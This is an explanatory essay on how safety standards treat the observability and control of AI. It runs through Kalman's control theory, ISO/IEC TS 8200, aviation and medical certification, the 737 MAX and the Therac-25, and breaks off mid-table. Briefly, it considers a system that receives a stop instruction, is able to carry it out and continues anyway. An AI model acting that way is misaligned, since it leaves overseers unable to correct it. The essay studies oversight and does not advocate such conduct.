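# Safety standards for the observability and control of AI systems, and why they are hard to write

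## What is a safety standard, and what do observability and control mean?

A safety standard is an agreed document that sets out what a product, or the organisation that makes it, must do to be acceptably safe, and how anyone can check that it does. Such standards cover lifts, pacemakers and aircraft software, and committees are now writing them for artificial intelligence. Many of the AI documents rely on two properties, observability and controllability. Observability is how well the people responsible for a system can tell its state from what it shows or records. Controllability is the property that lets them intervene in how it works. Both terms come from control engineering, where they have exact mathematical definitions that do not fit large neural networks well.

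### Laws, standards, guidance and company policies

A legislature passes a law, and courts and regulators enforce it. A standard comes from a committee, usually with many members from industry, working under a body such as the International Organization for Standardization (ISO) or the International Electrotechnical Commission (IEC). It is voluntary unless a law, a regulator or a contract makes it compulsory. Guidance is a regulator's explanation of how to meet a legal duty. Departing from it is not in itself illegal, but a company that does so should expect the regulator to ask why. A company policy, such as an AI developer's safety framework, binds only the company that wrote it, and that company can usually change it.

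Laws tend to lack detail. The AI Act, the European Union's main law on artificial intelligence, requires the makers of certain systems to design them so that people can oversee them effectively, but it leaves the maker to judge what "effectively" means for a given product (Pouget and Zuhdi, 2024, *AI and Product Safety Standards Under the EU AI Act*). Standards can supply the missing detail, and they differ in what they give an inspector to check.

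Some standards specify the results a product must achieve. The European Commission's specification for medical tests that detect HIV or SARS-CoV-2 sets how many experiments a maker must run, whether experts or laypeople administer the test, what to measure and which thresholds the test must pass. Others require a design feature. IEEE 7001, a transparency standard for autonomous systems from the Institute of Electrical and Electronics Engineers, includes a requirement for a function that gives users, on request, a brief and immediate explanation of the system's latest activity. A standard can also prescribe a development process. Under IEC 61508, which covers the safety of electronic systems and their software, engineers assign one of four "safety integrity levels" based on the risk a failure would pose, then use a table to look up the practices required at that level. Management-system standards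 cover the organisation rather than the product. The AI example is ISO/IEC 42001, from 2023, which sets requirements for how a company assigns responsibility for its AI systems, assesses their risks and reviews its own performance.

A standard that specifies a result protects the public most directly, but someone has to be able to measure that result. Pouget and Zuhdi observe that many AI standards concentrate on governance, transparency and human control but are vague on technical specifics, which they attribute to the lack of mature methods for verifying learned software. A company can therefore manage its processes exactly as a standard requires while nobody knows how its model will behave in an unfamiliar situation.

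In the EU, a voluntary standard can acquire legal force. The Commission asks the European standards bodies, chiefly CEN and CENELEC, to write a "harmonised standard" in support of a particular law. Once the Commission has cited the standard in the EU's Official Journal, a company that follows it gets a "presumption of conformity", meaning that regulators assume the company meets the legal requirements the standard covers, and anyone who disagrees has to show why. A company may instead prove compliance in its own way, but it must then do the work itself and accept the legal uncertainty. Under the AI Act, this matters most for high-risk AI systems, such as those in medical devices and education, on which the Act places its main duties.

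### Observability and control in engineering

The engineering definitions go back to Rudolf Kalman's 1960 paper *On the General Theory of Control Systems*, in which he tried to establish what kind of information one needs to control a machine, and how much. He started from the system's state, the smallest set of numbers one must know now to predict what the system will do later. A system is observable if measuring its outputs over a finite time is enough to work out its state exactly. It is controllable if, from any state, some series of inputs can bring it to a chosen resting state in a finite time.

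For a system that moves in steps and obeys linear equations, both properties reduce to a calculation. Write $x_k$ for the state at step $k$, $u_k$ for the input and $y_k$ for the measurement:

$$x_{k+1} = A x_k + B u_k, \qquad y_k = C x_k$$

If the state consists of $n$ numbers, the system is observable exactly when the matrix with rows $C, CA, \dots, CA^{n-1}$ has rank $n$, meaning it has $n$ rows none of which is a linear combination of the others. If $A$ has an inverse, the system is controllable exactly when the matrix with columns $B, AB, \dots, A^{n-1}B$ has rank $n$. Kalman (1963), in *Mathematical Description of Linear Dynamical Systems*, gave the tests in this form for systems that change continuously, and the algebra is the same for systems that change in steps.

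Take a cart on a straight track. Its state is its position and its velocity. Every second the position grows by the velocity, and the velocity stays as it is:

$$A = \begin{pmatrix} 1 & 1 \\ 0 & 1 \end{pmatrix}$$

Suppose that the only sensor measures position, so $C = (1 \;\; 0)$. Then $CA = (1 \;\; 1)$, and the two rows are independent:

$$\begin{pmatrix} C \\ CA \end{pmatrix} = \begin{pmatrix} 1 & 0 \\ 1 & 1 \end{pmatrix}, \quad \text{rank } 2$$

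The cart is observable, because a reading of 3 metres followed by one of 5 metres reveals a velocity of 2 metres per second. If a speedometer replaces the position sensor, $C = (0 \;\; 1)$ and $CA$ is also $(0 \;\; 1)$, so the rows are identical and the rank is 1. Two carts rolling at the same speed then give the same readings for ever, even if one is at the start of the track and the other is a kilometre along it. Lecture slides from Stanford include the general result that if $n$ successive readings cannot determine the state of an $n$-number system, a longer series cannot either. Yadav's *Output feedback control, Observability and observer design* works through the continuous version of this example and finds that a single sensor reporting the sum of position and velocity is enough to recover both.

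Control follows the same pattern. With a motor that changes velocity, $B$ is the column $(0, 1)$ and $AB$ is $(1, 1)$. These columns are independent, so the rank is 2. If the cart is 3 metres past the origin and moving away at 2 metres per second, the operator can bring it to rest at the origin with two pushes, the first changing its velocity by −7 metres per second and the second by +5. With a device that only shifts the cart's position, $B$ and $AB$ are both $(1, 0)$, so the rank is 1. The operator can put the cart anywhere on the track but cannot change its velocity.

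Larger systems often pass these tests in part. Kalman proved that any linear system divides into four parts, according to whether inputs affect them and whether outputs reveal them. Applying inputs and recording outputs from outside identifies only the part that is both controllable and observable. One of his examples is a circuit with a coil and a capacitor in matched proportions. Starting from rest, it draws the same current as a plain resistor whatever voltage one applies, even though magnetic flux and charge build up and drain away inside. Gilbert (1963) noted that a system that is not observable has modes of behaviour that nobody can determine from the available outputs. This is a problem for safety because inspectors can often test a system only from outside.

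### The ISO/IEC definitions

ISO/IEC's *Controllability of automated artificial intelligence systems* (2024), numbered TS 8200, applies these ideas to AI in words. TS stands for "technical specification", which standards bodies use as a forerunner to a full standard while much remains uncertain. Following it does not by itself give a presumption of conformity in the EU.

ISO/IEC define controllability as the property of an AI system that lets a controller, meaning an authorised human or another external agent, intervene in its functioning. The system must represent its state to the controller in a way that makes control possible, and it must accept and carry out the controller's instructions, which change its state. Most of the rest of their document covers how control passes from one party to another.

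The two conditions resemble Kalman's observability and controllability, but they come with no rank test and use "state" differently. Kalman's state is the full set of numbers that determines the system's future, whereas the ISO/IEC state is one of several phases of operation, such as "parked" or "driving". ISO/IEC recommend that designers choose states that are meaningful for the system's purpose, last long enough to test, and are visible to qualified people through logs or debugging tools. This is sound advice for a warehouse robot, but it assumes that someone can list the states.

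TS 8200 defines a safe state as one that neither has nor leads to unwanted consequences or loss of control. All other states are unsafe, including uncertain ones. An out of control state is an unsafe state in which the system cannot listen for or execute feasible control instructions, for instance because of a broken connection, a defect, a shortage of resources or a security problem.

Whether a state is safe depends on what it "leads to", so calling it safe requires predicting what follows from it. This is easy for a parked robot and hard for a model halfway through a long task. The definition of "out of control" is narrower than ordinary usage because it requires inability. It does not clearly cover a system that receives a stop instruction, is able to carry it out, and continues anyway.

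### Why the definitions fit neural networks badly

Programmers write the rules of conventional software, but a learning system gets its behaviour from training. A neural network consists of many layers of simple calculations. Each layer multiplies the numbers it receives by adjustable numbers called weights, adds up the products, applies a simple non-linear function and passes the results on. At the start the weights are arbitrary and the output is useless. The developer runs an example through the network, measures how far the output is from the desired one, adjusts every weight slightly to shrink the error, and repeats this an enormous number of times. The largest models have up to trillions of weights, none of them chosen by hand. A language model built this way splits text into tokens (words or pieces of words), passes them through its layers, produces one more token, adds it to the text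 and repeats the process.

The developer of such a model can print out every weight and every activation (the intermediate numbers that the layers compute). By Kalman's test this is the best possible case, because every state variable is visible and the rank condition holds trivially. But this helps much less than one would hope, because the developer still has to interpret the numbers, and more access won't solve that problem. The cart's two numbers had names and units before anyone measured them, while no activation is labelled "about to give a false answer". Amo Alonso and Pavone (2026) explain in *Controllable AI* that the feature an engineer cares about, such as the toxicity of a text or the speed of a robot, is latent in the activations and has to be extracted from them.

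Pouget and Zuhdi compare conventional software to an engine and a learned model to the human body. Engineers can take an engine apart, check that each component behaves as intended, and then check the assembly. They can't check a trained network this way because it has no components whose intended behaviour is written down. The software part of IEC 61508 recommends against using AI in safety-critical systems for much the same reason.

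Engineers can read and steer some features of a network. In the method that Amo Alonso and Pavone describe, they collect activations from examples that people have labelled, then fit a linear formula, $\zeta = W^{\top} h + b$, that turns the activations $h$ into a score $\zeta$ for one feature. A small program monitors the score while the model runs. Whenever the score leaves an allowed band, the program applies the smallest correction to the activations that brings the score back. On the language model Llama-3-8B, this reduced negative sentiment while the text stayed as natural as before. On a simulated robot, it slowed the movements without lowering the success rate. But the method covers only features that somebody thought of and labelled in advance, and it works only as far as a linear formula can capture them. Amo Alonso and Pavone judge that the calculations of the network as a whole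 are too high-dimensional and too strongly non-linear for the tools of linear systems. Kalman noted in 1960 that he had only "fragmentary results" for non-linear cases.

Researchers have also built the rank condition into some networks. *Mamba* is a family of language models built around a recurrence that resembles the cart's equations. *When control meets large language models* (2026) describes versions of Mamba in a form that makes the hidden state recoverable from the outputs, but what the numbers in that state represent remains an open question.

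Users and outside inspectors see only the text, so they have an access problem as well as an interpretive one. *Meanings and Feelings of Large Language Models* (2024) applied the observability test from their position and found that, for GPT-2, more than 30% of distinct hidden histories produced the same visible text, even over as many as 100 successive outputs. GPT-2 is a very old model, so the percentage should not be applied to current ones, but one transcript can still be compatible with several internal histories, including different hidden instructions from the provider.

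Controllability runs into trouble of its own. Cheng, Amo Alonso and colleagues (2026), in *GenCtrl*, treated models as sealed boxes and estimated which outputs a user can bring about from nearly any starting conversation. Their method is repeated sampling. Divide the possible outputs into $N$ categories and draw

$$m \ge \max\left(N, \frac{\log(\delta/N)}{\log(1-p)}\right)$$

samples. With confidence $1-\delta$, the samples will then include every category that turns up with probability $p$ or more. For ten categories, 95% confidence and $p = 5\%$, that comes to 104 samples.

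They tried this on deliberately easy tasks. In one, a user asked three small language models for a story with a given degree of formality, on a scale from 0 to 1, and corrected them over five turns. None of the three could be steered across the whole scale with a plain request, but two could when the user supplied five worked examples. Image generators did worse. When asked for between 0 and 20 objects, the best one was typically off by about three and a half. Among the language models, control improved with size, and the largest had 14 billion weights, so the results probably understate how well bigger models can be controlled. The limits of the guarantee are more lasting. It holds only for the kinds of prompt that the tester sampled, and it can miss outcomes rarer than $p$, which is a problem when the concern is a rare disaster.

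All of this applies to a frozen system, whose developer fixes the weights on release. The version tested is therefore the version in use, although its behaviour still varies with the text or images it receives. An adaptive system keeps changing its weights in use. In the cart example, this would mean that the matrix $A$ changes while the cart is rolling, so last month's rank test applies only to an earlier $A$. TS 8200 has separate requirements for such continuous learning systems.

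Agents add a difficulty even when the weights are frozen. An agent is an AI system that takes a series of actions through software tools or machines with little human input between them. The model issues a command, receives the result as new text, and uses it to choose the next command. Any changes the agent has made to files, accounts or machinery become part of the state that matters for safety. Amo Alonso and Pavone regard this as the hardest level to govern, because the controller can add instructions and watch actions but cannot read or write the state of the outside world. For example, a stop instruction may halt the model at once, but it cannot undo an email the agent has already sent.

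## How does aviation certify software, and why does machine learning not fit?

To get software approved by aviation regulators, an aircraft maker lists what each function could do to the people on board if it failed. The more severe the worst outcome, the more evidence the maker must produce about the software behind that function. Airliners have an excellent safety record under this scheme. But it assumes that people wrote the software and can give a reason for each line, and nobody can explain a trained neural network that way.

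### From hazard to evidence

Engineers start with a functional hazard assessment. They take each function of the aircraft, such as braking or displaying airspeed, and ask what happens if it stops, starts when it should not, or gives a wrong result without warning. They then put each failure into one of five severity categories. European and American guidance limits how often, on average, a failure in each category may occur.

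| Category | Worst effect | Limit per flight hour | Development assurance level |
|---|---|---|---|
| Catastrophic | Many deaths, usually with loss of the aircraft | $10^{-9}$ | A |
| Hazardous | Serious or fatal injury to a few people, or a crew too overloaded to rely on | $10^{-7}$ | B |
| Major | Possible injuries, significantly more work for the crew | $10^{-5}$ | C |
| Minor | Slightly more work for the crew, some inconvenience | $10^{-3}$ (for reference) | D |
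| No safety effect | None | None | E |

The strictest figure comes from a rough calculation. Accident records showed about one serious accident per million flight hours, and failures of the aircraft's own systems caused about a tenth of them. Regulators wanted new designs to do no worse, and they assumed that an airliner has around a hundred possible catastrophic failures:

$$10^{-6} \times \frac{1}{10} \times \frac{1}{100} = 10^{-9}$$

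One aircraft would have to fly for more than 100,000 years to reach a billion hours. Hardware engineers meet such targets by combining parts. If a sensor fails about once in 100,000 hours, a function that relies on it alone can just meet the limit for major failures. With a second, independent sensor, the chance that both fail in the same hour is $10^{-5} \times 10^{-5} = 10^{-10}$. The rules also require that no single failure can cause a catastrophe, however improbable that failure is.

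Software needs different treatment because it does not wear out. A programming error is present from the first flight and takes effect whenever an input triggers it. Every copy of the program contains the same error, so a second copy gives no protection. No one can test software for long enough to measure a rate of one failure in a billion hours, so regulators ask for rigour in development instead of a number. The category of the worst failure the software could cause sets its development assurance level, which determines what the developer has to show. Meeting level A does not prove a failure rate of $10^{-9}$ per hour, but a developer who has met all its requirements is expected to have left few errors undetected.

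For software, that list is DO-178C, which the American body RTCA published in 2011 and its European counterpart EUROCAE issued as ED-12C. It has 71 objectives for software at level A, 69 at level B, 62 at level C and 26 at level D. Two of its requirements are the hardest for machine learning to meet.

The first is traceability. The developer breaks the system's requirements down into high-level software requirements, breaks those down into low-level ones detailed enough to code from, and then writes the code. Every item must be linked to the requirement it serves and to the lower-level requirements or code that implement it. An inspector can then trace any line of code back to the reason it is there.

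The other demand is structural coverage. Developers derive their tests from the requirements, then measure which parts of the code the tests exercised. If the tests missed a part, then a test or a requirement is missing, or the code should not be there. At level C, the tests must run every statement at least once. At level B, they must also make every decision come out both true and false, and at level A they must also show that each condition within a decision can change the outcome by itself. For example, a rule might raise the spoilers if the wheels are turning and the lever is armed. One test with both conditions true covers the statement, and a second with either condition false covers the decision. Level A needs three tests: both true, only the first false, and only the second false. Level D requires neither structural coverage nor tracing down to the code.

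### The Boeing 737 MAX

Rigorous coding does not correct a bad requirement. Two Boeing 737 MAX airliners crashed, off Indonesia in October 2018 and in Ethiopia in March 2019, killing 346 people. A small piece of conventional software, the Maneuvering Characteristics Augmentation System (MCAS), played a central part in both accidents. MCAS tilted the tailplane to push the nose down when a sensor indicated that the wing was meeting the air at too steep an angle. The aircraft had two of these sensors, but MCAS used only one on any flight. In both accidents that sensor gave false readings, and MCAS responded as its requirements specified.

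Boeing had rated an unwanted activation in normal flight as "major" because it assumed that pilots would recognise and counter it within a few seconds. A function with that rating is allowed to depend on a single sensor. During development, Boeing increased how far each activation moved the tailplane from 0.6 to 2.5 degrees but kept the rating. A US House committee later reported that a Boeing test pilot had taken more than ten seconds to respond in a simulator and found the result catastrophic.

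The crews had little chance of observing the system's state. Before the first crash, the pilots' manuals did not explain MCAS, and no cockpit display showed that it was active. A warning that the two sensors disagreed did not work on most of the fleet, because a software error made it depend on an optional display. The pilots instead received a burst of other alarms, including false stall and airspeed warnings.

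Control failed as well. On older 737s, pulling back on the control column stopped the automatic system from trimming the nose down, but Boeing disabled that feature for MCAS. Thumb switches on the column could override MCAS, but it could start again five seconds after the pilot released them. Two other switches cut the power to the trim motor. The Ethiopian crew used them, but at high speed the air pressed on the tailplane too hard for the crew to move it with the hand wheel. After they restored the power, MCAS pushed the nose down again.

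Boeing's redesign compares both sensors, allows one activation per event, and limits MCAS's authority to what a pilot can overcome with the column. These are all changes to requirements. DO-178C checks code against requirements, so it could not catch the worst faults, which were in a hazard rating based on a guess about how people would behave.

### Why a trained model breaks the chain

In 2019 SAE International, an American engineering standards body, and EUROCAE, its European counterpart, set up a joint committee on AI, which SAE calls G-34 and EUROCAE calls WG-114. Its members come from industry, regulators and universities. Its first task was to identify where existing standards don't work for AI. It published its findings as a statement of concerns, SAE International's *Artificial Intelligence in Aeronautical Systems* (2021).

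The committee later summarised the gap for the US Federal Aviation Administration (FAA) in a slide presentation, SAE International and EUROCAE's *ARP6983 / ED-324* (2025). In conventional engineering, people write down what they know as requirements, design software that others can read and audit, and trace the source code to functional needs. In machine learning, data replaces much of what people would otherwise write as requirements. A machine develops the low-level design, which people cannot directly understand or trace directly to any functional need.

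An inspector who asks why one weight among several million is 0.031 can be told only that this value helped to reduce the error on the training examples. Structural coverage is no more informative. Bezzecchi, Fabre and Cofer point out in *Finding Common Ground for Airborne Machine Learning Certification* that every neuron takes part in processing every input, so a single test case can achieve 100% coverage. The figure is therefore meaningless for a network. A coverage tool can flag an untested branch in the spoiler program because the line never ran, but it can't flag a network's untested response to a snow-covered runway, because that response is spread over the same weights as everything else.

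### The draft standard, worked through for a runway detector

The committee's new standard, which SAE will publish as ARP6983 and EUROCAE as ED-324, leaves the existing standards in place and adds a layer for machine learning between the system and its code. A camera-based runway detector is a good example because the industry has worked on it for years. Airbus has demonstrated one, and the company Daedalean studied the certification problems with the FAA and the European Union Aviation Safety Agency (EASA), as *LARD* (2023) records.

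*Formal and Practical Elements for the Certification of Machine Learning Systems* (2023) describes a typical design. A camera sends images to a trained model, which predicts the positions of the runway's four corners and gives an uncertainty for each. A geometric calculation converts the corner positions into the aircraft's position and orientation, and a conventional tracking program follows them from frame to frame. Satellite navigation and the instrument landing system, which uses radio beams from the airport, provide separate guidance.

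**Hazard assessment** hardly changes. If the detector stops giving output, the pilots use the other aids or abandon the landing. If it places the runway 50 metres too far left, without warning, in cloud and close to the ground, everyone on board could die. If the maker therefore restricts the detector to giving advice in clear daylight, when the pilots can see the runway themselves, a wrong answer might count as major, which leads to level C. The maker could not use the draft standard at any higher level.

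Next the maker draws a boundary around the machine learning constituent, which consists of one or more models plus the data processing needed to run them. The maker treats the constituent as a single unit for assurance. Here it would contain the model and the code that crops and scales its images. The camera driver, the geometric calculation and the tracker stay outside and go through DO-178C as usual.

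**Requirements and operating domain.** The maker then specifies what the constituent must achieve and under what conditions. *Unifying Runtime Monitoring Approaches for Safety-Critical Machine Learning* (2026) gives an operating domain for this task. The runway has distinctive markings and is fully visible, the weather is good and the daylight clear, and the aircraft is inside the approach cone of exactly one runway. Permitted ranges for six parameters define that cone. The domain partly replaces the missing trace from requirement to code. The maker cannot show which requirement produced an output, but can show that the output arose under conditions the evidence covers. The definition also accounts for what the dataset's image generator can produce. It leaves out fog, when pilots would most welcome the help.

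Training, validation and test data must be correct, complete and representative of the operating domain. The detector needs images across the permitted range of distances, angles and light, each with the runway's corners accurately marked. The test set should include runways that are absent from the training set, because a model can do well on familiar airports by memorizing them. Most of the LARD images are synthetic, so a manufacturer who used them would also have to show that they are close enough to real camera images.

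EASA uses "learning assurance" to mean all the planned work that gives adequate confidence that the developer has found and corrected errors in the learning process. Developers must show that the model meets its requirements, performs adequately on inputs it has not seen, and stays stable when an image changes slightly. EASA also wants a quantified bound on how much worse the model may perform outside its training data, and has funded research into how to produce one.

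Under DO-178C, an error is something to find and remove, whereas SAE International and EUROCAE equate safety in machine learning with meeting set performance thresholds and accepted error rates. At ten images a second, a detector processes 36,000 images an hour, so one that is right 99.9% of the time still gets 36 wrong. The rest of the system has to handle those errors. A tracker can discard a single odd frame, but it helps little if the same shadow misleads the detector for five seconds, because the wrong outputs are then consistent with one another.

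Engineers usually draw conventional development as a V, with requirements going down one side and verification coming up the other. The draft links two Vs into a W. The first V ends with a trained and verified model. In the second, the maker installs that model on the aircraft's computers and has to show that it still computes the same function. Rounding the weights to suit a smaller chip, for example, can shift a predicted corner. *Implementation of airborne ML models with semantics preservation* (2025) proposes a formal definition of "the same" for this step. Bezzecchi and colleagues add that the maker has to check the model after integrating it into the wider system, because testing pieces of software or hardware separately is not enough.

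Makers of a vision-based landing system can check its inputs against the operating domain and its outputs against geometry, since four runway corners that could not belong to a flat rectangle must be wrong. But what the model computes in between remains obscure. *Mechanistic Interpretability for Learning Assurance of a Vision-Based Landing System* (2026) argues that results on held-out data cannot be sufficient for assurance and proposes also monitoring the model's internal features, though it accepts that a full explanation of every decision remains out of reach. Such monitoring would give inspectors some useful extra evidence, but it would not replace traceability.

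### What the first issue leaves out, and when it will appear

The first issue covers only supervised learning, in which the model learns from examples with known answers. It excludes adaptive systems, so the maker must freeze the model before use. It goes no higher than level C for aircraft and comparable levels for air traffic management. The committee left out information security and human factors and set up separate groups to study them.

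The draft understandably leaves out human factors, a large subject with its own specialists, but an assurance level can depend on how pilots respond to errors. The runway detector was assigned level C only on the assumption that pilots would notice a wrong answer. Boeing made the same kind of assumption about MCAS. If the assumption is wrong, a maker could follow every step of the draft for the learned component and still have the wrong assurance level. This is more likely because automation tends to make pilots less aware of what the aircraft is doing.

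Agreement has been slow even on this limited scope. The first SAE ballot, which closed in April 2025, drew about 1,800 comments. In August 2025 the committee planned a second ballot for March 2026 and publication in June 2026, but EUROCAE's *WG-114* page still lists ED-324 as a draft with a target of 31 December 2026, and neither body had published it by early December. The studies of human factors and security have the same target date. A collection of worked use cases, originally due in the second quarter of 2026, has moved to June 2027. So has a study of reinforcement learning, in which a model learns by trial and error.

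### Europe writes the rules first, America starts from projects

EASA classifies AI by how much authority people give it. The levels in the table come from EASA's (2026) presentation to Asian and Pacific regulators. The subdivisions come from Halldale's *Navigating the Runway*, where Andrew Mitchell, head of training at the flying school FTE Jerez, describes them.

| Level | What the AI does | Subdivisions |
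|---|---|---|
| 0 | Gathers and analyses information, with no direct user and no link to a decision | None |
| 1 | Assists a person, who decides | 1A supports perception and analysis, 1B supports decisions |
| 2 | Takes decisions or actions automatically under human oversight | 2A cooperation, 2B collaboration |
| 3 | Operates with little or no human intervention in real time | 3A a person can override it, 3B nobody can |

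These levels are separate from the development assurance levels. A level 1 system can still be dangerous if a pilot relies on it at the wrong moment, so EASA uses both scales to decide how much evidence to ask for.

EASA began with individual projects. After an applicant proposed putting a neural network in a small aircraft, EASA's *Trustworthiness of Machine Learning based Systems* (2022) made the objectives in an otherwise non-binding concept paper a condition of approval. EASA is now drafting general rules, because Article 108 of the EU's AI Act requires aviation law to take account of the Act's requirements for high-risk AI systems. It published its first proposal, Notice of Proposed Amendment 2025-07, in November 2025. The proposal covers levels 1 and 2, and supervised and unsupervised learning, as Unmanned Airspace's *EASA opens consultation on AI in aviation* reported. EASA told Halldale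 that it had limited how critical the first systems may be and that it would not permit learning during operation. Developers may retrain a model on the ground and introduce the new version through a controlled change process.

The consultation closed in March 2026. As of September, EASA had not answered the comments, according to *EASA Prepares for More AI in the Cockpit* (Ryan, 2026). A second proposal will adapt the general framework to specific areas of aviation, such as aircraft design and air traffic management.

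In June 2026, EASA released Proposed Issue 03 of its AI concept paper, which goes beyond its draft rules by extending the guidance to level 3, reinforcement learning, and symbolic AI (systems that reason from an explicit store of knowledge). EASA (2026) took comments until 12 August. A summary on a personal website, *When the Co-Pilot Is an Algorithm* (2026), describes two forms of oversight for level 3. In one, a remote person steps in when the system raises an alert. In the other, a separate "operational oversight system" replaces the person watching. This oversight system is a controller in the ISO/IEC sense. If it is also a learning system, its maker faces the same gap in the evidence.

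The FAA started later and works from concrete applications. It prefers to use existing rules where they suffice and to settle new questions in an "issue paper" for each project. Its 2024 roadmap calls frozen systems "learned" AI and adaptive ones "learning" AI, and limits early approvals to learned AI. Bezzecchi and colleagues, who work at Leonardo, Airbus and Collins Aerospace, describe a pioneering case from Collins, a small neural network that recommends a cruising altitude and replaces an algorithm that needed much more computation. Collins deliberately chose a level D function, and the FAA approved a method of showing compliance. But this case is unusually easy. The pilot makes the decision, level D does not require tracing down to the code, and the older algorithm can supply a reference answer, which nobody has for every image a runway detector might see.

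The FAA also objects that ED-324 itself focuses mostly on how developers make the model and too little on the finished model. The FAA wants applicants to set requirements for the finished model's measurable properties, including its expected error, the confidence in that figure, its sensitivity to small changes in the input, and how completely the data covers the valid inputs. For the runway detector, sensitivity would mean how far the corners move when a few pixels change. This is the better target, because passengers' safety depends on how the finished model behaves. But each of these measurements is only as good as the images it is based on, so the FAA will still need much of the evidence about data that ED-324 requires.

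The FAA and EASA have reason to align their requirements, since a manufacturer that must certify a model twice may decide against it. In June, Ryan (2026) reported in *FAA, EASA To Streamline Advanced Aviation Approvals* that the agencies' leaders would hold regular joint reviews of certification routes and flight-deck automation.

### Is it right to admit only bounded uses?

Both agencies start with frozen models in narrow roles where a failure does limited harm. The main argument for this is that the available evidence is adequate only for such systems. The maker of a runway detector can state its operating domain, sample that domain and monitor its edges, and pilots with other instruments can survive the detector's mistakes. Each approved system also produces records of real flights, which regulators can use before they allow more ambitious systems. The European Cockpit Association, which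 represents pilots, takes a stricter position. It told Halldale that "black box" systems are unsuitable for safety-critical functions and that people must remain the sole decision-makers.

Critics can reply that this leaves out the systems people worry about most: those that keep learning, those that act without supervision, and general-purpose models that can attempt almost any task. Experience with the small cases is also unlikely to carry over. Ten years of good altitude recommendations would provide little evidence about a network that flies the aircraft. General-purpose models have a deeper problem, because certification begins with a function and a list of the ways it can fail. There is no such list for an agent that can write software, send messages and operate machinery, so there is no worst case from which to set an assurance level.

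According to *When the Co-Pilot Is an Algorithm*, EASA's Proposed Issue 03 treats artificial general intelligence as impossible to certify at present, but leaves limited room for ready-made language models in less critical roles. Mitchell says EASA expects no approvals at level 2 or 3A before 2035, and none at 3B until about 2050.

The cautious approach is right for aviation. An airliner cannot carry passengers without a certificate, so a system that falls outside the rules stays on the ground, and the downside of excluding it is a delayed benefit. The approach is much harder to copy in fields where developers may release a product without approval. If a standard there covers only bounded systems, developers can still release the others with no standard to meet.

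## How does medicine approve software that will keep changing?

Aviation's draft standard for machine learning covers only frozen models. The US Food and Drug Administration (FDA), however, lets medical device manufacturers retrain an authorised model and release the new version without another application, provided that the FDA has approved the kind of change and the test for it in advance. This scheme builds on general rules for medical software, which were heavily influenced by a series of radiation accidents in the 1980s.

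### The Therac-25 overdoses

The Therac-25, a radiotherapy machine from Atomic Energy of Canada Limited (AECL), treated patients with either electrons or X-rays. To produce X-rays, it fired a far more powerful electron beam at a metal target. If the target was out of place, that beam could hit the patient directly. The earlier Therac-20 had hardware interlocks, which stopped the beam when the parts were in the wrong position. AECL left them out of the Therac-25 and relied on software.

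*An Investigation of the Therac-25 Accidents* (Leveson and Turner, 1993) documents six massive radiation overdoses between June 1985 and January 1987, which caused deaths and serious injuries. In two of the cases, the operator selected X-rays by mistake and corrected the entry within seconds. The screen showed the correction, but the program had changed only some of the machine's settings. According to *The Therac-25 Incidents*, the Therac-20 had the same software error, but its interlocks limited the consequences.

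AECL's remedy included a circuit that detects an unsafe level of radiation and stops the beam after one pulse. The circuit doesn't depend on the treatment software, so it also protects against errors that nobody has found yet. The general lesson was that software should not be a patient's only protection against a catastrophe. The industry has applied this lesson unevenly. Three decades later, Leveson observed in *The Therac-25* that software often controls the hardware backups that remain.

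### What ISO 14971 and IEC 62304 require

ISO 14971, one of two international standards that now apply here, covers risk management for all medical devices. For a program that warns hospital staff when a patient may be developing sepsis, a life-threatening reaction to infection, the manufacturer first states the intended use and foreseeable misuse, then lists the ways the program could contribute to harm. A missed case could delay antibiotics, and too many false alarms could lead nurses to ignore the real ones. For each harm, the manufacturer estimates its severity and probability, then compares the result with the limits of acceptable risk it set beforehand.

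If a risk is too high, the manufacturer must try a safer design first, then protective measures, and only then warnings and training. It must verify that each measure is in place and works, check whether the measure creates new risks, and judge whether the benefits outweigh the remaining risk. It records all this in a risk management file, so that an inspector can trace each hazard to the evidence that it has been controlled. After release, the manufacturer must keep updating the file, using information from actual use to revise its risk estimates. The standard does not define how much risk is acceptable, so two manufacturers can both follow it and set different limits.

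IEC 62304 covers the software itself. Engineers assign the software a safety class by assuming it will fail and asking what harm could follow, given any protection outside it. Class A software cannot cause unacceptable risk, class B could cause a minor injury, and class C could cause a serious injury or death. An independent hardware safeguard can lower the class, which gives manufacturers a reason to keep one. For every class, the manufacturer produces a development plan, requirements, and test records. Classes B and C also need an architecture, and class C needs a detailed design for each unit of code. The manufacturer also records every version and every reported problem. Before changing released software, it must analyse what the change could affect and repeat the relevant tests.

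IEC 62304 uses the term "software of unknown provenance" for components that the manufacturer did not develop under these controls. The manufacturer has to state what it needs from these components and, for the higher classes, review their published faults. A neural network causes the same trouble here as in aviation, since its detailed design is a list of weights. But the rules on versions, problem reports and changes are fairly easy to apply to a trained model.

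### Why a single approval does not suit a retrained model

In the United States, a manufacturer generally needs a new submission for any change that could significantly affect a device's safety or effectiveness. Retraining can easily do that because it may alter every weight in the model. Most AI devices use a route called 510(k), which requires the manufacturer to show that its device is "substantially equivalent" to one already on the market. *Machine Learning-Enabled Medical Devices Authorized by the US Food and Drug Administration* (Almarie, Gonzalez-Gonzalez and colleagues, 2025) reports a median review time of 151 days for the AI devices that FDA cleared this way in 2024. A manufacturer that retrained its model every three months would have a newer version ready before FDA had cleared the previous one.

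A frozen model can still become less accurate if a hospital buys new scanners, changes a laboratory test or starts to treat different patients. But if the manufacturer can retrain the model at will, the evidence FDA reviewed could soon have little bearing on the device being sold.

### The predetermined change control plan

FDA proposed predetermined change control plans in 2019 and authorised the first ones as early as 2020, according to Covington's *FDA Releases Highly Anticipated Discussion Paper on Generative AI-Enabled Medical Devices* (2026). Congress gave the plans an explicit legal basis in 2022. FDA's final guidance is *Marketing Submission Recommendations for a Predetermined Change Control Plan* (2024), which it reissued in August 2025 with the same three components.

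In the description of modifications, the manufacturer lists each planned change and the performance the changed device must reach. FDA wants the list to be short and each change to be specific enough to test. The manufacturer also says how often it expects to update the model, whether every hospital will get the same version, and whether people or software will install each update. FDA is willing to consider automatic updates, and therefore adaptive systems, but suggests that manufacturers limit how much these updates can change the device.

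The modification protocol describes how the manufacturer will collect data, retrain the model, test it and release it. The developers must have no access to the test data, and the manufacturer must set the acceptance criteria in advance. The manufacturer compares each new version with both the original device and the version before it. If a new version fails because of the change itself, the manufacturer records the failure and does not release that version.

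The impact assessment describes the benefits and risks of each change, how the changes affect one another, and their combined effect. Two changes that are harmless separately may cause problems together, such as when one lowers the alarm threshold and the other adds a noisier sensor.

A change qualifies only if it keeps the device within its intended use and is meant to maintain or improve safety or effectiveness. FDA illustrates the boundary with hypothetical devices:

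| Device | Change a plan can cover | Change that needs a new submission |
|---|---|---|
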